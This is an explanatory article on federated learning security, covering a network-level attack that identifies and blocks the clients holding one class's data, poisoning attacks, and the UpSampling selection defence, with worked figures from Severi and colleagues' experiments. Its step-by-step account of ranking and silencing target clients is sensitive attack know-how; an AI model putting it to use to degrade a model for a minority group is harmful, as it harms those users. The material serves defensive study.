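# Up-sampling helpful clients to defend federated learning against dropping and poisoning attacks

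## How federated training works and how one group's accuracy can be attacked

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stays with the people or organisations who hold it. A central server sends the current model to a set of clients, such as phones, hospitals or banks. Each client trains the model on its own data and returns only the resulting change, called the update. The server then combines the updates into a new shared model. *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016) introduced the name and the standard method, Federated Averaging (FedAvg). *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) lists early uses in Google's Gboard keyboard and Apple's QuickType keyboard and "Hey Siri" detector, as well as proposed uses in drug discovery, reinsurance and hospital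 records.

The server never sees the data, so it depends on the updates that reach it. An attacker can make the model fail for one group while it still works for everyone else, either by blocking the few clients that hold the group's data or by sending corrupted updates. Severi, Jagielski and colleagues (2022) studied both attacks in *Network-Level Adversaries in Federated Learning* and proposed a defence, UpSampling, in which the server estimates which clients help the group and selects them more often.

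### One round of FedAvg

The server selects m of the n clients in each round. Round t starts from f_(t−1), the global model from the previous round.

1. The server picks m of the n clients at random. Phones usually volunteer only while they are idle, charging and on unmetered wi-fi, so in practice the draw is among the clients available at that hour.
2. The chosen clients download f_(t−1) and a training program.
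3. Each chosen client i makes a few passes over its own data, adjusting the model by gradient descent. The difference between the model it ends with and the model it downloaded is its update, U_i.
4. The clients upload their updates, and the server averages them.
5. The server adds that average, scaled by a learning rate η, to the global model and sends out the result:

f_t = f_(t−1) + η × (U_1 + U_2 + … + U_m) / m

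Severi and colleagues write FedAvg as a plain mean across clients. McMahan and colleagues weight each client by its number of training examples, which gives the same result when all clients hold equal amounts of data. Local training reduces communication, which is the scarce resource when clients are phones. In McMahan and colleagues' 2016 experiments, it took 10 to 100 times fewer rounds than a method in which clients reported after every gradient step.

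A single client has little effect on the model in any one round. Severi and colleagues set η to 0.25 and m to 10, so each update moved the global model by a fortieth of the update's size. A client has a larger effect if it takes part in many rounds or belongs to a group of clients whose updates point in the same direction.

FedAvg averages whichever updates arrive, so it does not require all m. Avent and colleagues expect 5% or more of the phones in a round to fail or drop out because a battery runs low or a connection breaks, and a server may also discard slow clients to save time. Missing updates are therefore normal, and a few more need not raise suspicion.

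### Phones and institutions

Researchers distinguish cross-device training, where the clients are phones or other small devices, from cross-silo training, where they are organisations. For cross-device training, Avent and colleagues give typical orders of magnitude: a population of a million to ten billion devices, 50 to 5,000 devices in each round, and 500 to 10,000 rounds. A given device will probably take part at most once, and the server keeps no identifier that would let it select that device again. Cross-silo training typically involves between 2 and 100 organisations. They are almost always available, the server can identify each one, and most take part in every round. *A Field Guide to Federated Optimization* (2021) puts the upper end of the cross-silo range in the hundreds and adds that each device may hold less data than each organisation.

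The difference matters for any defence that keeps a record of clients, because clients must return and the server must recognise them. Severi and colleagues describe their setting as cross-device, but they simulated 60 or 100 clients, with 10 selected per round, for 100 to 300 rounds. The average client therefore took part between 10 and 50 times. A phone in a population of Gboard's size would not take part that often, so the results apply most directly to medium-sized pools of returning clients. If a dozen hospitals all take part in every round, the server has no client selection to change.

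### When a class depends on a few clients

Data are independent and identically distributed (IID) when every sample comes independently from the same distribution. Assigning the training examples to clients at random would give each client a small, representative sample of the whole. Real clients' data are usually non-IID, meaning that their distribution differs from client to client. A phone holds what one person types and photographs, and a hospital's records reflect the patients who live nearby.

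Clients' data can differ in several ways. People write the same letter with different strokes, give different labels to the same thing, or hold different amounts of data. Label skew, in which some classes appear on some clients but hardly at all on others, matters most here. Avent and colleagues give the examples of kangaroos, which people photograph in Australia or in zoos, and emoji that only one demographic uses.

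Under label skew the model can learn a class only from the clients that have it. Call the class or group under attack the target population, the clients that hold its data the target clients, and their number k. With random selection, a round contains on average

m × k / n

target clients. Take one of the settings that Severi and colleagues used: n = 60, m = 10 and k = 15. The average is 10 × 15 / 60 = 2.5 target clients per round. Chance makes some rounds poorer than others. Severi and colleagues estimate that roughly 5.6% of rounds contain no target client at all, from the approximation (1 − k/n)^m; counting the possible selections exactly gives about 4.2%.

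If an attacker blocks 5 of the 15 target clients, the average number of target updates that arrive per round falls to 1.7, and the share of rounds with none rises to about 14%. With 10 blocked, the average is 0.8, and nearly four rounds in ten have no target updates. These rounds may undo earlier learning as well as delay new learning. Severi and colleagues found target clients easier to identify on their more complex datasets, and they suggest one reason is that the model's error on the class rises markedly whenever a round includes no target client.

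### Overall accuracy can hide the damage

Attacks on training are broadly either untargeted or targeted. An untargeted attack aims to lower the model's overall accuracy or stop the model from converging. A targeted attack aims to damage the model's behaviour on a chosen part of the data while leaving the rest unaffected. Many targeted attacks in the literature are backdoors, which teach the model to give a chosen wrong answer when a certain feature is present. For example, Avent and colleagues describe a classifier that labels green cars as birds. In the attacks discussed here, the attacker wants to lower the model's accuracy on the target population (the "target accuracy") and does not much mind which wrong answers the model gives.

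Targeted attacks are harder to notice because overall accuracy falls by only s × d, where s is the target population's share of the test data and d is the fall in its accuracy. Severi and colleagues tested such an attack on DBPedia-14, a collection of short texts in 14 equally common categories. Their attacker could read unencrypted updates and blocked five clients. Accuracy on one category fell from 87% to 17%, while accuracy on the full test set fell from 96% to 91%. This matches the formula, since 70 points divided by 14 is 5. Similarly, a keyboard model could fail completely on a language that 1% of its users speak, and its overall accuracy would fall by only one point.

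Even the five-point fall is visible only to someone who knows what the model would have scored without the attack, which the operator of a system under attack does not know. Separate test data for each group would reveal the problem, but only if the operator has thought of the right groups and has labelled examples of them. Low target accuracy can also occur without an attack, since models tend to do badly on classes with few clients.

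### Dropping and poisoning

A dropping attack stops chosen clients' updates from reaching the server. The attacker needs no access to the clients or the server, only a position on the network path between them. Severi and colleagues list several possibilities: a jammer near a wireless client, a compromised router, a hijacked internet route, or a compromised machine in a relay network that carries the traffic. A jammer must be physically close to its victims, so scattered clients are hard to silence this way. A router is harder to take over but may carry the traffic of many clients. The most natural attacker is a government or company that controls the network in the region where the target population lives. It could, for instance, degrade word prediction in a minority language. Encryption hides an update's content, but an observer on the network can still see which clients are communicating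 with the server and cut them off.

Poisoning means corrupting a client's training data or its update to damage the global model. An attacker who can reach only the data might relabel every example of one class as another and let the client train as usual on the result. An attacker who controls the client's software can send any update. This attacker can do anything the first can, because poisoned data harms the model through the update it produces. The attacker may be a legitimate participant, someone who has broken into a participant's device, or someone who has registered fake clients. *Upholding Robustness in Federated Learning* (P V, Gupta and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, treats collusion as an especially serious case. One attacker who runs many clients, real or invented, can have them all push the global model in the same direction.

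Random selection limits a poisoner because a malicious client can act only when the server picks it. Earlier studies often ignored this limit and assumed a fixed number of attackers in every round. *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the server picks 10 of 100 clients per round. To have a 99% chance of getting at least four malicious clients into a round, an attacker must control about 70 of the 100. The paper also reports experiments that limited malicious clients to between 1% and 10% of the pool, selected clients at random and included unreliable devices and connections. Under these conditions, several attacks that had looked consistently strong became erratic or failed, though others still worked well on images and text. The published results cover only backdoors, so they are indirect evidence about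 attacks on a whole class.

Dropping does not have this limit, because an attacker on the network can act whenever the server picks one of the victims, without waiting for it to pick a client the attacker controls. Dropping also makes poisoning more effective by removing honest updates that would have corrected the model after a poisoned one.

### What the server can change

The server controls which clients it selects, how much weight each update gets in the average, and how large an update may be. Basic FedAvg gives every available client the same chance of selection, gives every update a weight of 1/m, and sets no limit on update size.

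Many defenses change how much weight the server gives each update. P V and colleagues describe methods in which the server trains a reference model on a small trusted dataset and gives more weight to updates that point in a similar direction. Other methods replace the mean with a median, or discard the most extreme values before averaging, which amounts to giving outliers zero weight. Defenses that limit the size of updates usually use clipping, which shrinks any update whose norm exceeds a set value and so limits the influence of an attacker who sends a greatly magnified one.

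Neither of these methods helps when an update never arrives. In the example above, with 5 of the 15 target clients blocked, the server could double the weight of every target update it receives, but in 14% of rounds it receives none. Extra weight also amplifies any mistakes or poison in a client's update, and it adds no new data. Weighting can also harm small groups if it removes honest updates that an attacker would want to block. Honest clients with unusual data send unusual updates, and Avent and colleagues warn that a rule that discards updates far from the median may treat a long tail of ordinary users as noise.

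Selection acts earlier and over more rounds. If the server doubled the chance of picking each of the ten target clients that the attacker had not blocked, the average number of target updates per round would rise from 1.7 to about 3.3, and fewer than 2% of rounds would have none. Over a hundred rounds, the model would learn from a different mix of data. However, each round still has only m places, so every other client would take part less often, and a server that misjudges which clients are helpful may give those places to a poisoner. Selection is already uneven in normal practice. McMahan and colleagues pointed out that speakers of American and British English plug in their phones at different hours, so the time of day affects which group is selected more often.

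Deployed systems make little use of any of this. Jimenez-Gutierrez, Falkouskaya and colleagues (2025), in *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning*, reviewed more than 200 papers and found that FedAvg is still the most widely used way of combining updates. They also concluded that non-IID data make poisoning easier and weaken the standard defences against it. Chen and colleagues compared 14 federated-learning platforms from industry and universities. All of them offer FedAvg, and 11 provide no security guarantee against malicious clients. Several also support secure aggregation, cryptography that shows the server only the sum of the updates. This protects clients' privacy but hides the individual updates that most weighting schemes rely on. The server can still choose which clients to select, but to choose well it has to work out which ones matter to the target population. An attacker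 who wants to block those clients also has to identify them first.

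## The 2022 dropping attack and how it finds the clients that matter

Blocking clients at random does little harm to any one class. If 15 of 60 clients hold the target class, an attacker who blocks five at random blocks only 1.25 of those 15 on average. The attacker therefore needs a way to find the clients that hold the class. Severi and colleagues presented one at the IEEE Conference on Communications and Network Security in 2022. Their procedure, Client Identification, ranks clients by how much the model improves on target data in the rounds they join.

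### What the attacker can see

The study compares three attackers on the network. The strongest reads unencrypted traffic, including every client's update. Severi and colleagues do not expect such an attacker in practice and use it to measure the greatest possible damage. A more realistic attacker can see which clients take part in each round, but encryption hides what they send. The weakest also faces encryption and can watch only a fixed subset of the clients.

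An observer can still learn a good deal from encrypted traffic. *Fingerprinting Deep Learning Models via Network Traffic Patterns in Federated Learning* (2025) describes an attack that tries to identify the type of model being trained from the size, direction and timing of encrypted packets.

All three attackers also need a labelled sample of the target population, D\*, on which to test the model, and the global model after every round, which they get by joining as an ordinary client. In the study's version of FedAvg, the server sends each new model to every client, so controlling one client is enough. The attack would be harder if the server sent the model only to the clients it had just selected. With 10 of 60 clients selected per round, a single attacking client would receive two successive models only about once in 36 rounds. Pejó, Tótth and Biczók (2020), in *Quality Inference in Federated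 Learning with Secure Aggregation*, suggest this restriction, and hiding which clients take part, as protection against a similar way of scoring clients.

### The experiments

| Dataset | Content | Clients (n) | Examples per client | Target clients (k) | Target class's share of their data | Rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EMNIST | handwritten digits | 100 | about 1,000 | 9, 12 or 15 | 50% | 100 |
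| FashionMNIST | grey-scale images of 10 types of clothing | 60 | 400 | 15 | 60% | 200 or 300 |
| DBPedia-14 | short texts in 14 categories | 60 | 1,000 | 15 | 60% | 200 or 300 |

The target population was always one whole class. Each of the 10 clients selected per round made two passes over its data. All results are averages of four runs, so differences of a few points may be due to chance.

In this split, at least half of each target client's data belongs to the target class, and the other clients have no examples of it. Most real splits are less clean, and an attacker would probably find it harder to rank the clients if many of them held a few examples each.

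### The loss-difference score

Client Identification uses the loss, a number that measures how wrong the model's predictions are. ℓ(f, D\*) denotes the loss of model f on the target sample. The attacker proceeds as follows.

1. It computes the loss of the old global model, ℓ(f_(t−1), D\*).
2. It computes the loss again after the round and subtracts. With encrypted traffic it can test only the new global model, so the fall in loss is L_t = ℓ(f_(t−1), D\*) − ℓ(f_t, D\*). With plain traffic it can test each client's own model instead, which gives a separate figure for every client.
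3. It credits the result. With plain traffic each client gets its own figure. With encrypted traffic everyone who took part in the round gets the same L_t.
4. It averages each client's figures over the rounds in which that client took part. This average is the loss-difference score.
5. It ranks the clients and picks the k_N with the highest scores.

After waiting T_N rounds, the attacker blocks these clients' updates whenever the server selects them. It can keep scoring clients in later rounds and revise the list.

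A small example shows why shared credit is noisier. Suppose two of four clients take part in each round, and only client A holds target data. A's update alone would lower the target loss by 0.6. Updates from B, C and D would each raise it by 0.2, because training on their data moves the model towards other classes. For simplicity, assume that a round changes the loss by the average of its two clients' effects.

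| Round | Clients | Fall in target loss | A's score | B's score | C's score | D's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B | 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.20 | – | – |
| 2 | C, D | −0.2 | 0.20 | 0.20 | −0.20 | −0.20 |
| 3 | A, C | 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.00 | −0.20 |
| 4 | B, D | −0.2 | 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.00 | −0.20 |
| 5 | B, C | −0.2 | 0.20 | −0.07 | −0.07 | −0.20 |

An attacker who saw the separate updates would score A at 0.6 and B at −0.2 after the first round. With shared credit, A and B are still tied after three rounds because B has appeared only alongside A, and the tie breaks when B appears without A. After five rounds, A leads B by only 0.27, compared with 0.8 when the updates are visible separately. D has the lowest score because it never shared a round with A, although it is no worse than B or C.

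Averaging also discards information about who a client's partners were. Pejó and colleagues show that each round can be written as an equation, such as (A + B) / 2 = 0.2. The five equations in the example have exactly one solution, in which A is 0.6 and each of the others is −0.2. In real training, a client's effect varies by chance and shrinks as the model improves, so they instead used simple rules that add or subtract points depending on how a round compares with neighbouring rounds.

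### How long the attacker has to wait

If the attacker starts blocking too early, its scores are unreliable. If it waits too long, the model will already have learned the class.

With plain traffic a single appearance reveals a good deal about a client, so the main delay is waiting for the target clients to appear. This is a version of the coupon collector's problem, which asks how many boxes of cereal a person must buy to get every coupon when each box contains a random one. While j target clients have yet to appear, a round brings in m × j / n of them on average. Severi and colleagues treat this as the chance of seeing a new one, which gives an expected wait of n / (m × j) rounds. Adding up the waits for the first k_N of the k target clients gives

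(n / m) × (1/k + 1/(k−1) + … + 1/(k−k_N+1)).

For n = 60, m = 10 and all 15 target clients, this is 6 × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/15), or about 20 rounds. Severi and colleagues approximate the sum as ln 15 and get about 16. The true average is slightly below 20 because one round can bring in several new clients at once. *Asymptotic Results for Uniform Group Drawing in the Coupon Collector's Problem* (2026) proves the corresponding result for a full set of coupons, showing that drawing small groups of distinct coupons takes slightly fewer draws than the ordinary formula divided by the group size. An attacker who wants only five of the 15 clients needs two or three rounds.

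Severi and colleagues analyse a cautious strategy for encrypted traffic. Whenever a round fails to improve the model on the target class, the attacker concludes that no target client took part and removes all ten participants from its list of suspects. They estimate that only about 5.6% of rounds are like this. They calculate that after 26 rounds on average, 30% of the remaining suspects would be target clients, barely better than the 25% (15 of 60) expected from guessing. The loss-difference score does much better in practice because it uses the size of the change in every round. On DBPedia, 10 of the 15 highest-ranked clients at round 30 (67%) were target clients.

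The problem resembles group testing, which Robert Dorfman proposed in 1943 for screening American army recruits for syphilis. A laboratory mixes several people's blood and tests the mixture, and a negative result clears the whole group. A training round is like a mixed sample, but the change in loss is a much less reliable test, and the attacker cannot choose who goes into each group. Choosing the groups helps a great deal. In *FedGT* (Xhemrishi, Östman and colleagues, 2023), the server assigns clients to overlapping groups in advance and uses the pattern of positive tests to identify the malicious ones. Xhemrishi, Graell i Amat and Pejó (2025), in *Detect & Score*, say that random selection limits how accurately Pejó and colleagues' earlier method detects misbehaving clients. Severi and colleagues suggest that more sophisticated group-testing algorithms could also improve their procedure,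 which would help both attackers and defenders.

### How many target clients it found

The table gives the average number of target clients among the 15 highest-ranked clients, for k = 15. Picking 15 clients at random would find an average of 2.25 on EMNIST and 3.75 on the other two datasets.

| Dataset and traffic | Round 10 | Round 20 | Round 30 | Round 50 | Round 70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
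| EMNIST, plain | 9.5 | 12 | 14.25 | 14 | 14 |
| EMNIST, encrypted | 4 | 3.75 | 4.75 | 6.25 | 7 |
| FashionMNIST, plain | 12 | 14.75 | 14.75 | 15 | 15 |
| FashionMNIST, encrypted | 6.5 | 8.5 | 9 | 10.5 | 11 |
| DBPedia, plain | 13.25 | 15 | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| DBPedia, encrypted | 7 | 9 | 10 | 11.25 | 11.75 |

The plain-traffic results fit the coupon-collector estimate. The attacker found all 15 target clients on DBPedia by round 20. For EMNIST's 100 clients, the formula gives 33 rounds, and the number of targets found levelled off at about 14 from round 30.

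Shared credit accounts for most of the errors on DBPedia. With n = 60, m = 10 and k = 15, rounds with a given target client contain on average 0.85 more target clients than rounds with a given non-target client. But the number of target clients among the other nine participants varies by chance, with a standard deviation of about 1.2. One round is therefore weak evidence about any one client, so the attacker has to average over several. If this were the only source of noise and the loss fell in proportion to the number of target clients, the ranking would find roughly 10 of the 15 target clients by round 30 and 12 by round 70. The actual figures were 10 and 11.75.

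The same calculation for EMNIST predicts that the attacker would find about 11 of the relevant clients by round 70, but it found only 7, so something else must be making the scores less distinct there. The model may forget simple digits less easily in rounds without them.

### What blocking them does

Severi and colleagues started blocking at round 30 in the encrypted experiments. For comparison, they tested an attacker who blocked clients at random and one who knew some of the target clients in advance and blocked them starting in the first round. The table shows accuracy on the target class at the end of training, after 100 rounds for EMNIST and 200 for the other datasets, with k = 15.

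| Dataset and accuracy without attack | Clients blocked | Random choice | Identified, encrypted | Identified, plain | Known in advance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EMNIST, 80% | 5 | 82% | 78% | 74% | 66% |
| EMNIST, 80% | 10 | 81% | 76% | 50% | 40% |
| FashionMNIST, 55% | 5 | 53% | 38% | 23% | 32% |
| FashionMNIST, 55% | 10 | 53% | 13% | 3% | 9% |
| DBPedia, 53% | 5 | 54% | 6% | 1% | 6% |
| DBPedia, 53% | 10 | 47% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

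On DBPedia, an attacker who could not read the encrypted updates cut target accuracy from 53% to 6% by blocking five clients, while blocking five at random had no effect. Under this attack, target accuracy fell from 19% halfway through training to 6% at the end, even though most of the target clients could still send updates. The same attack was weak on EMNIST because the attacker had found fewer than five of the 15 target clients when it started blocking. Most of the clients it blocked did not hold the target class, and losing them barely affected the model.

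On FashionMNIST, the attacker who read unencrypted traffic did more damage than the one who knew the target clients in advance, despite starting later. Chance may explain part of the gap, but the first attacker's score also favours the target clients whose updates help most, while the second attacker knows only which clients hold the target class.

The damage varies widely between classes. In longer runs of 300 rounds, with encrypted traffic and five clients blocked, accuracy on three DBPedia categories fell from 54% to 12%, from 87% to 22% and from 60% to 12%. On three FashionMNIST classes, the same attack reduced accuracy from 47% to 39%, from 95% to 94% and from 87% to 82%. The ten remaining target clients were enough to teach the model an easy type of clothing. The large drops therefore apply to classes that are hard to learn or easily forgotten.

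Overall accuracy fell by an average of only 1% with encrypted traffic and 3.88% with plain traffic, so the attack is easier to spot in the server's participation records than in the model's accuracy. If the attacker always blocks the same five clients, the records will show that the server repeatedly selects them but they never report. Jimenez-Gutierrez and colleagues recommend tracking such patterns over time. An attacker could respond by blocking its victims only some of the time, but then some of their updates would get through.

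### Rounds without the target class

Much of the damage comes from how often a round contains no usable data from the target class. On EMNIST with n = 100, m = 10 and k = 9, the same approximation gives about 39% of rounds with no target client even without an attack, and about 74% with no unblocked target client after the attacker blocks six of the nine. The exact calculation gives 37% and 73%.

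The EMNIST experiments with advance knowledge are a good test of this explanation because the blocking lasts for all of training. The next table combines the runs with 9, 12 and 15 target clients and sorts them by how many of those clients the attacker left unblocked.

| Target clients left | Originally | Rounds with no target update | Final target accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 15 | 18% | 80% |
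| 12 | 12 | 26% | 78% |
| 10 | 15 | 33% | 66% |
| 9 | 9 | 37% | 66% |
| 8 | 12 | 42% | 61% |
| 6 | 9 | 52% | 50% |
| 5 | 15 | 58% | 40% |
| 4 | 12 | 65% | 31% |
| 3 | 9 | 73% | 23% |
| 0 | any | 100% | 0% |

Target accuracy never rises as the share of empty rounds grows, whatever the original number of target clients. Keeping ten of 15 target clients gave the same result as keeping all nine of nine, so blocking clients from the start has about the same effect as if they had never joined. The link between empty rounds and accuracy also explains why small groups are more vulnerable, because they start with more empty rounds and an attacker has fewer clients to block.

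### Attackers who see only some of the clients

An attacker who controls one region's network may see only a fraction of the clients. Severi and colleagues modelled this on FashionMNIST with encrypted traffic. They fixed a visible subset before the attack, varied how likely it was to include target clients, and let the attacker block ten clients within it. In one of the more favourable settings for the attacker, seeing 20 of the 60 clients let it reduce target accuracy by about 43.6% relative to the normal level. If that level was the 55% in the earlier table, accuracy fell to about 31%. An attacker who blocked the same number while seeing all 60 clients reduced it to 13%. A partial view therefore weakens the attack considerably, but less so if the target population is concentrated in the part of the network the attacker controls.

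*DIST-FL* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar effect with a different attacker, a malicious server operator whose aggregation software runs inside protected hardware. The operator cannot read the updates, but it can restore an earlier state and rerun a round, leaving out different clients each time and comparing the resulting models. This is a more direct test than averaging over randomly selected groups. In the demonstration, 30 of 100 clients held pictures of trucks, and the model recognised trucks poorly after the operator excluded 25 of those clients.

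The attack in *DROPFL* (Qian, Shen and colleagues, 2024) targets overall accuracy instead. The attacker controls a subset of clients and preferentially drops those with the highest Shapley values, which measure each client's average contribution across different combinations of clients. In one experiment with strongly non-IID data, test accuracy fell only from 47.8% to 44.5%. Losing a few valuable clients does the most damage when they are the main source of a particular class, and much less when the remaining clients hold data for the same task. A server with its own sample of that class can use the same loss-difference score to find those clients.

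## The UpSampling defence against dropping

UpSampling uses the attacker's ranking method to decide which clients the server should select more often. Severi and colleagues placed the defence at the server because the operator of a federated system often does not control the network. Whoever does control it can monitor faulty paths, secure the routing protocols or build relay networks that tolerate failures, but these measures may miss an attacker who drops only a few messages. A server with a large pool seldom selects any one client, so the losses are few and far apart, as Severi explains in a doctoral thesis with a chapter on the same work, *On the Robustness of Machine Learning Training in Security Sensitive Environments* (2024). The server also cannot tell whether an attacker, a compromised device or ordinary unavailability caused a missing update, but UpSampling works the same way in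 each case.

### The selection probabilities

The server needs its own labelled sample of the target population, D\*_S. It then proceeds as follows.

1. For the first T_S rounds it selects clients at random as usual and gives each one a loss-difference score on D\*_S.
2. It takes the k_S clients with the highest scores.
3. It gives each of these clients a selection probability of λ/n, which is λ times the ordinary 1/n.
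4. It gives every other client a probability of (n − k_S λ) / (n(n − k_S)).
5. It selects clients with these probabilities, updates the scores after the round and draws up the list again.

The probabilities sum to 1. The identified clients have k_S × λ/n between them, and the other n − k_S clients share what is left:

k_S × λ/n + (n − k_S) × (n − k_S λ) / (n(n − k_S)) = k_S λ/n + (n − k_S λ)/n = 1.

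The product k_S λ cannot exceed n, because the other clients would then have a negative probability of being selected. When k_S λ equals n, that probability is zero. With λ = 2, the server can therefore favour at most half of its clients.

For n = 60, k_S = 15 and λ = 2, the probability of selecting each identified client in a single draw rises from 1/60 to 1/30. For each of the other 45 clients, it falls from 1/60 to (60 − 30) / (60 × 45) = 1/90. The server fills ten places per round, so an identified client takes part in about one round in three instead of one in six, and any other client in about one round in nine. The 15 identified clients, a quarter of the total, therefore fill an average of five places per round. If the server draws clients one after another and cannot draw the same client twice in a round, this average falls to about 4.7.

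The published algorithm and results use a single factor λ, so the best-scoring client and the fifteenth have their weights raised by the same factor. In slides from a 2023 talk, Cristina Nita-Rotaru, one of the study's co-authors, describes raising each client's weight in proportion to its rank, which would favour the clients the server is surest about.

### Expected target updates and the results

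The average number of target updates per round explains most of the results against dropping. The averages below are calculated from the selection probabilities, not measured in the study. They assume that every client the attacker blocks holds the target class and that the server identifies all surviving target clients.

In the DBPedia experiments, the attacker blocked five of the 15 target clients, which lowered the average number of target updates per round from 2.5 to 1.67. Doubling the selection probability of the other ten raised that average to 3.33. When the attacker could read the updates, accuracy on class 1 fell from 87% to 17%. With UpSampling, accuracy was 96%.

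The attack on EMNIST was harsher. With nine target clients among 100, a round contained 0.9 target updates on average. The attacker blocked six of the nine, which cut the average to 0.3, and UpSampling raised it to 0.6. Accuracy on class 1 fell from 92% to 25% under the attack, and the defence raised it to 76%.

More generally, UpSampling restores the normal number of target updates if λ is at least k / (k − k_N), where k_N is the number of target clients the attacker blocks. With λ = 2, this holds as long as the attacker blocks no more than half of the target clients. The attacker blocked a third of them on DBPedia and FashionMNIST and two thirds on EMNIST, so target accuracy should end above normal on the first two datasets and below normal on the third. The next table shows the final accuracy, averaged over the three classes that Severi and colleagues attacked in turn.

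| Dataset and target clients blocked | Target updates per round: no attack | Dropping | Dropping with UpSampling | Target accuracy: no attack | Dropping | Dropping with UpSampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EMNIST, 6 of 9 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 71% | 20% | 53% |
| EMNIST, 8 of 12 | 1.2 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 80% | 40% | 68% |
| EMNIST, 10 of 15 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 84% | 56% | 75% |
| FashionMNIST, 5 of 15 | 2.5 | 1.67 | 3.33 | 76% | 70% | 84% |
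| DBPedia, 5 of 15 | 2.5 | 1.67 | 3.33 | 67% | 15% | 90% |

The prediction also holds for each class separately. In all nine EMNIST cases, the defended model did worse than the unattacked model, and in all six cases on the other datasets it did better.

Three clients selected at double the rate send as many updates as six selected at the ordinary rate. In the EMNIST experiments where the attacker knew the target clients in advance, accuracy on class 0 was 50% with six target clients left, 61% with eight and 66% with ten. With UpSampling, it was 44% with three left, 66% with four and 71% with five. The two attacks started at different times, so the figures need not match exactly, but they are close. Three clients hold only half as many examples of the digit as six, so the frequency of updates seems to have mattered more than the variety of the data for this task. That may not be true when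 the target is a language or a group of patients, where each client adds something different.

UpSampling helps most where accuracy on a class starts low. On DBPedia, accuracy on class 9 rose from its normal 60% to 91% despite the attack, while on FashionMNIST class 1 started at 95% and could gain little. Severi and colleagues note that the method could therefore help a neglected group even if nobody is attacking it, but their tables include no run of UpSampling without an attack. The comparison between 96% and 87% on DBPedia is between a defended model under attack and an ordinary model not under attack. It shows that the defence more than made up for the blocked clients, but not how much the attack still reduced accuracy.

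The defence can also be slow. On EMNIST with six of nine clients blocked, accuracy on class 1 was 39% halfway through training, compared with 75% without an attack, and most of the recovery came in the second half. On DBPedia, accuracy had reached 93% by the halfway point. An operator with few surviving target clients may need to train for longer as well as use the defence.

### When the server sees more than the attacker

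With ordinary encryption the server decrypts the updates and can score each client separately, while the attacker has to rely on shared credit. (Secure aggregation removes this advantage.) The same experiments with encrypted traffic gave these averages over the three classes:

| Dataset and clients blocked | No attack | Dropping | Dropping with UpSampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| EMNIST, 6 with k = 9 | 71% | 58% | 81% |
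| EMNIST, 8 with k = 12 | 80% | 72% | 87% |
| EMNIST, 10 with k = 15 | 84% | 76% | 90% |
| FashionMNIST, 5 with k = 15 | 76% | 72% | 87% |
| DBPedia, 5 with k = 15 | 67% | 15% | 92% |

Now the defended model also did better than the normal one on EMNIST, because the attacker often blocked the wrong clients. With k = 9, when blocking began at round 30, the attacker's nine highest-ranked clients included only 3.25 target clients on average, so at most about three of the six clients it blocked held the target class. If the server doubles the sampling rate of the six remaining target clients, a round contains 1.2 target updates on average, more than the normal 0.9.

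On DBPedia the attacker ranked clients much better, and blocking five clients was enough to reduce the average accuracy to 15%. The recovery came more from the ten surviving clients than from the attacker's mistakes. The largest gain over normal accuracy in any of these runs was 34 points, on DBPedia's class 9, where accuracy rose from 60% to 94%.

An attacker might recover some of the lost information by watching which clients the server selects. In the example with 60 clients, an up-sampled client takes part in about ten of 30 rounds and any other client in about three. Encryption does not hide participation, so after a few dozen rounds the selection pattern would show fairly clearly which clients the server has identified as helpful. An attacker that had been blocking the wrong clients could then switch to the right ones. The attacker in the experiments used only the loss-difference score,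 so the results with encryption may overstate the protection against an attacker that also counts how often each client takes part.

### Accuracy on the other classes

Each extra place given to a target client is taken from another client, so the defence could lower accuracy elsewhere. Accuracy on the full test set shows little sign of this. With plain traffic and DBPedia's class 1 as the target, it was 96% without an attack, 91% under dropping and 97% with UpSampling. On EMNIST, with six of nine clients blocked and class 1 as the target, the figures were 96%, 90% and 95%. Across all 15 combinations of dataset, class and k, the defended model's accuracy was never more than two points below the normal model's, and with encrypted traffic it was never lower.

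Severi and colleagues do not report accuracy on each non-target class. Their figures do allow an estimate of the average over those classes, because the classes are equally common. If there are c classes, the average over the others is

(c × overall accuracy − target accuracy) / (c − 1).

This gives about 87.0% without an attack and 86.6% with the defence for FashionMNIST's class 0 with encrypted traffic, and 96.7% and 97.0% for DBPedia's class 1. Because the published figures are whole percentages, differences of less than about a point are not meaningful, and the other classes as a whole seem to have lost little or nothing.

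Accuracy on one class could still have fallen substantially. A nine-point fall in a single FashionMNIST class would lower overall accuracy by less than one point, which a gain on the target class could easily offset. The classes most at risk are those the model confuses with the target. For example, FashionMNIST has separate classes for T-shirts and shirts, and a model trained more often on T-shirts may also start to label more shirts as T-shirts. Target accuracy would rise either way, since it measures only how many true T-shirts the model recognises. A table of errors for each class would show whether any class had lost accuracy.

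All of this evidence comes from one research group. Severi's thesis reprints the same results with further discussion. No independent replication of the defence seems to have appeared, although the group has released its code. The tables do not show how much the four runs behind each average differed, but the rise from 17% to 96% is far too large to be due to chance.

### Knowing the group and holding its data

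In the experiments, the server knew which class the attacker had chosen, but a real operator would have to guess. Severi suggests collecting data from several sensitive populations, monitoring the model's accuracy on each, and helping those where accuracy is low. This protects only the populations the operator thought to include.

The limit on k_S λ also restricts how many groups the server can help at once. With 60 clients and λ = 2, up-sampling two separate groups of 15 would use up all the selection probability, so the server would never select the other 30 clients. With three such groups, λ could not exceed 1.33. Overlapping groups would need less selection probability. If the server cannot help every group at once, it has to wait until it detects a drop in one group's accuracy, and by then the attack has already done some damage.

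A representative sample may be hard to get. The experiments had one because the target was one class of a standard dataset. Operators often choose federated learning because they cannot collect such data from the people concerned, and collecting it is likely to be harder for more sensitive groups. A biased sample can also harm some of the clients it is meant to help. Suppose the group speaks a minority language and the server's sample covers only one dialect. Clients who use another dialect may score poorly, and the server would then lower their selection probability from 1/60 to 1/90.

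A server without suitable data could up-sample users it already trusts. Severi mentions two ways to establish trust: client reputation scores, and protected hardware that can prove which software a device is running. Neither shows that a client holds data from the group in question, so the server would need another reason to think its trusted users include enough members of the group.

### Surviving clients and wasted places

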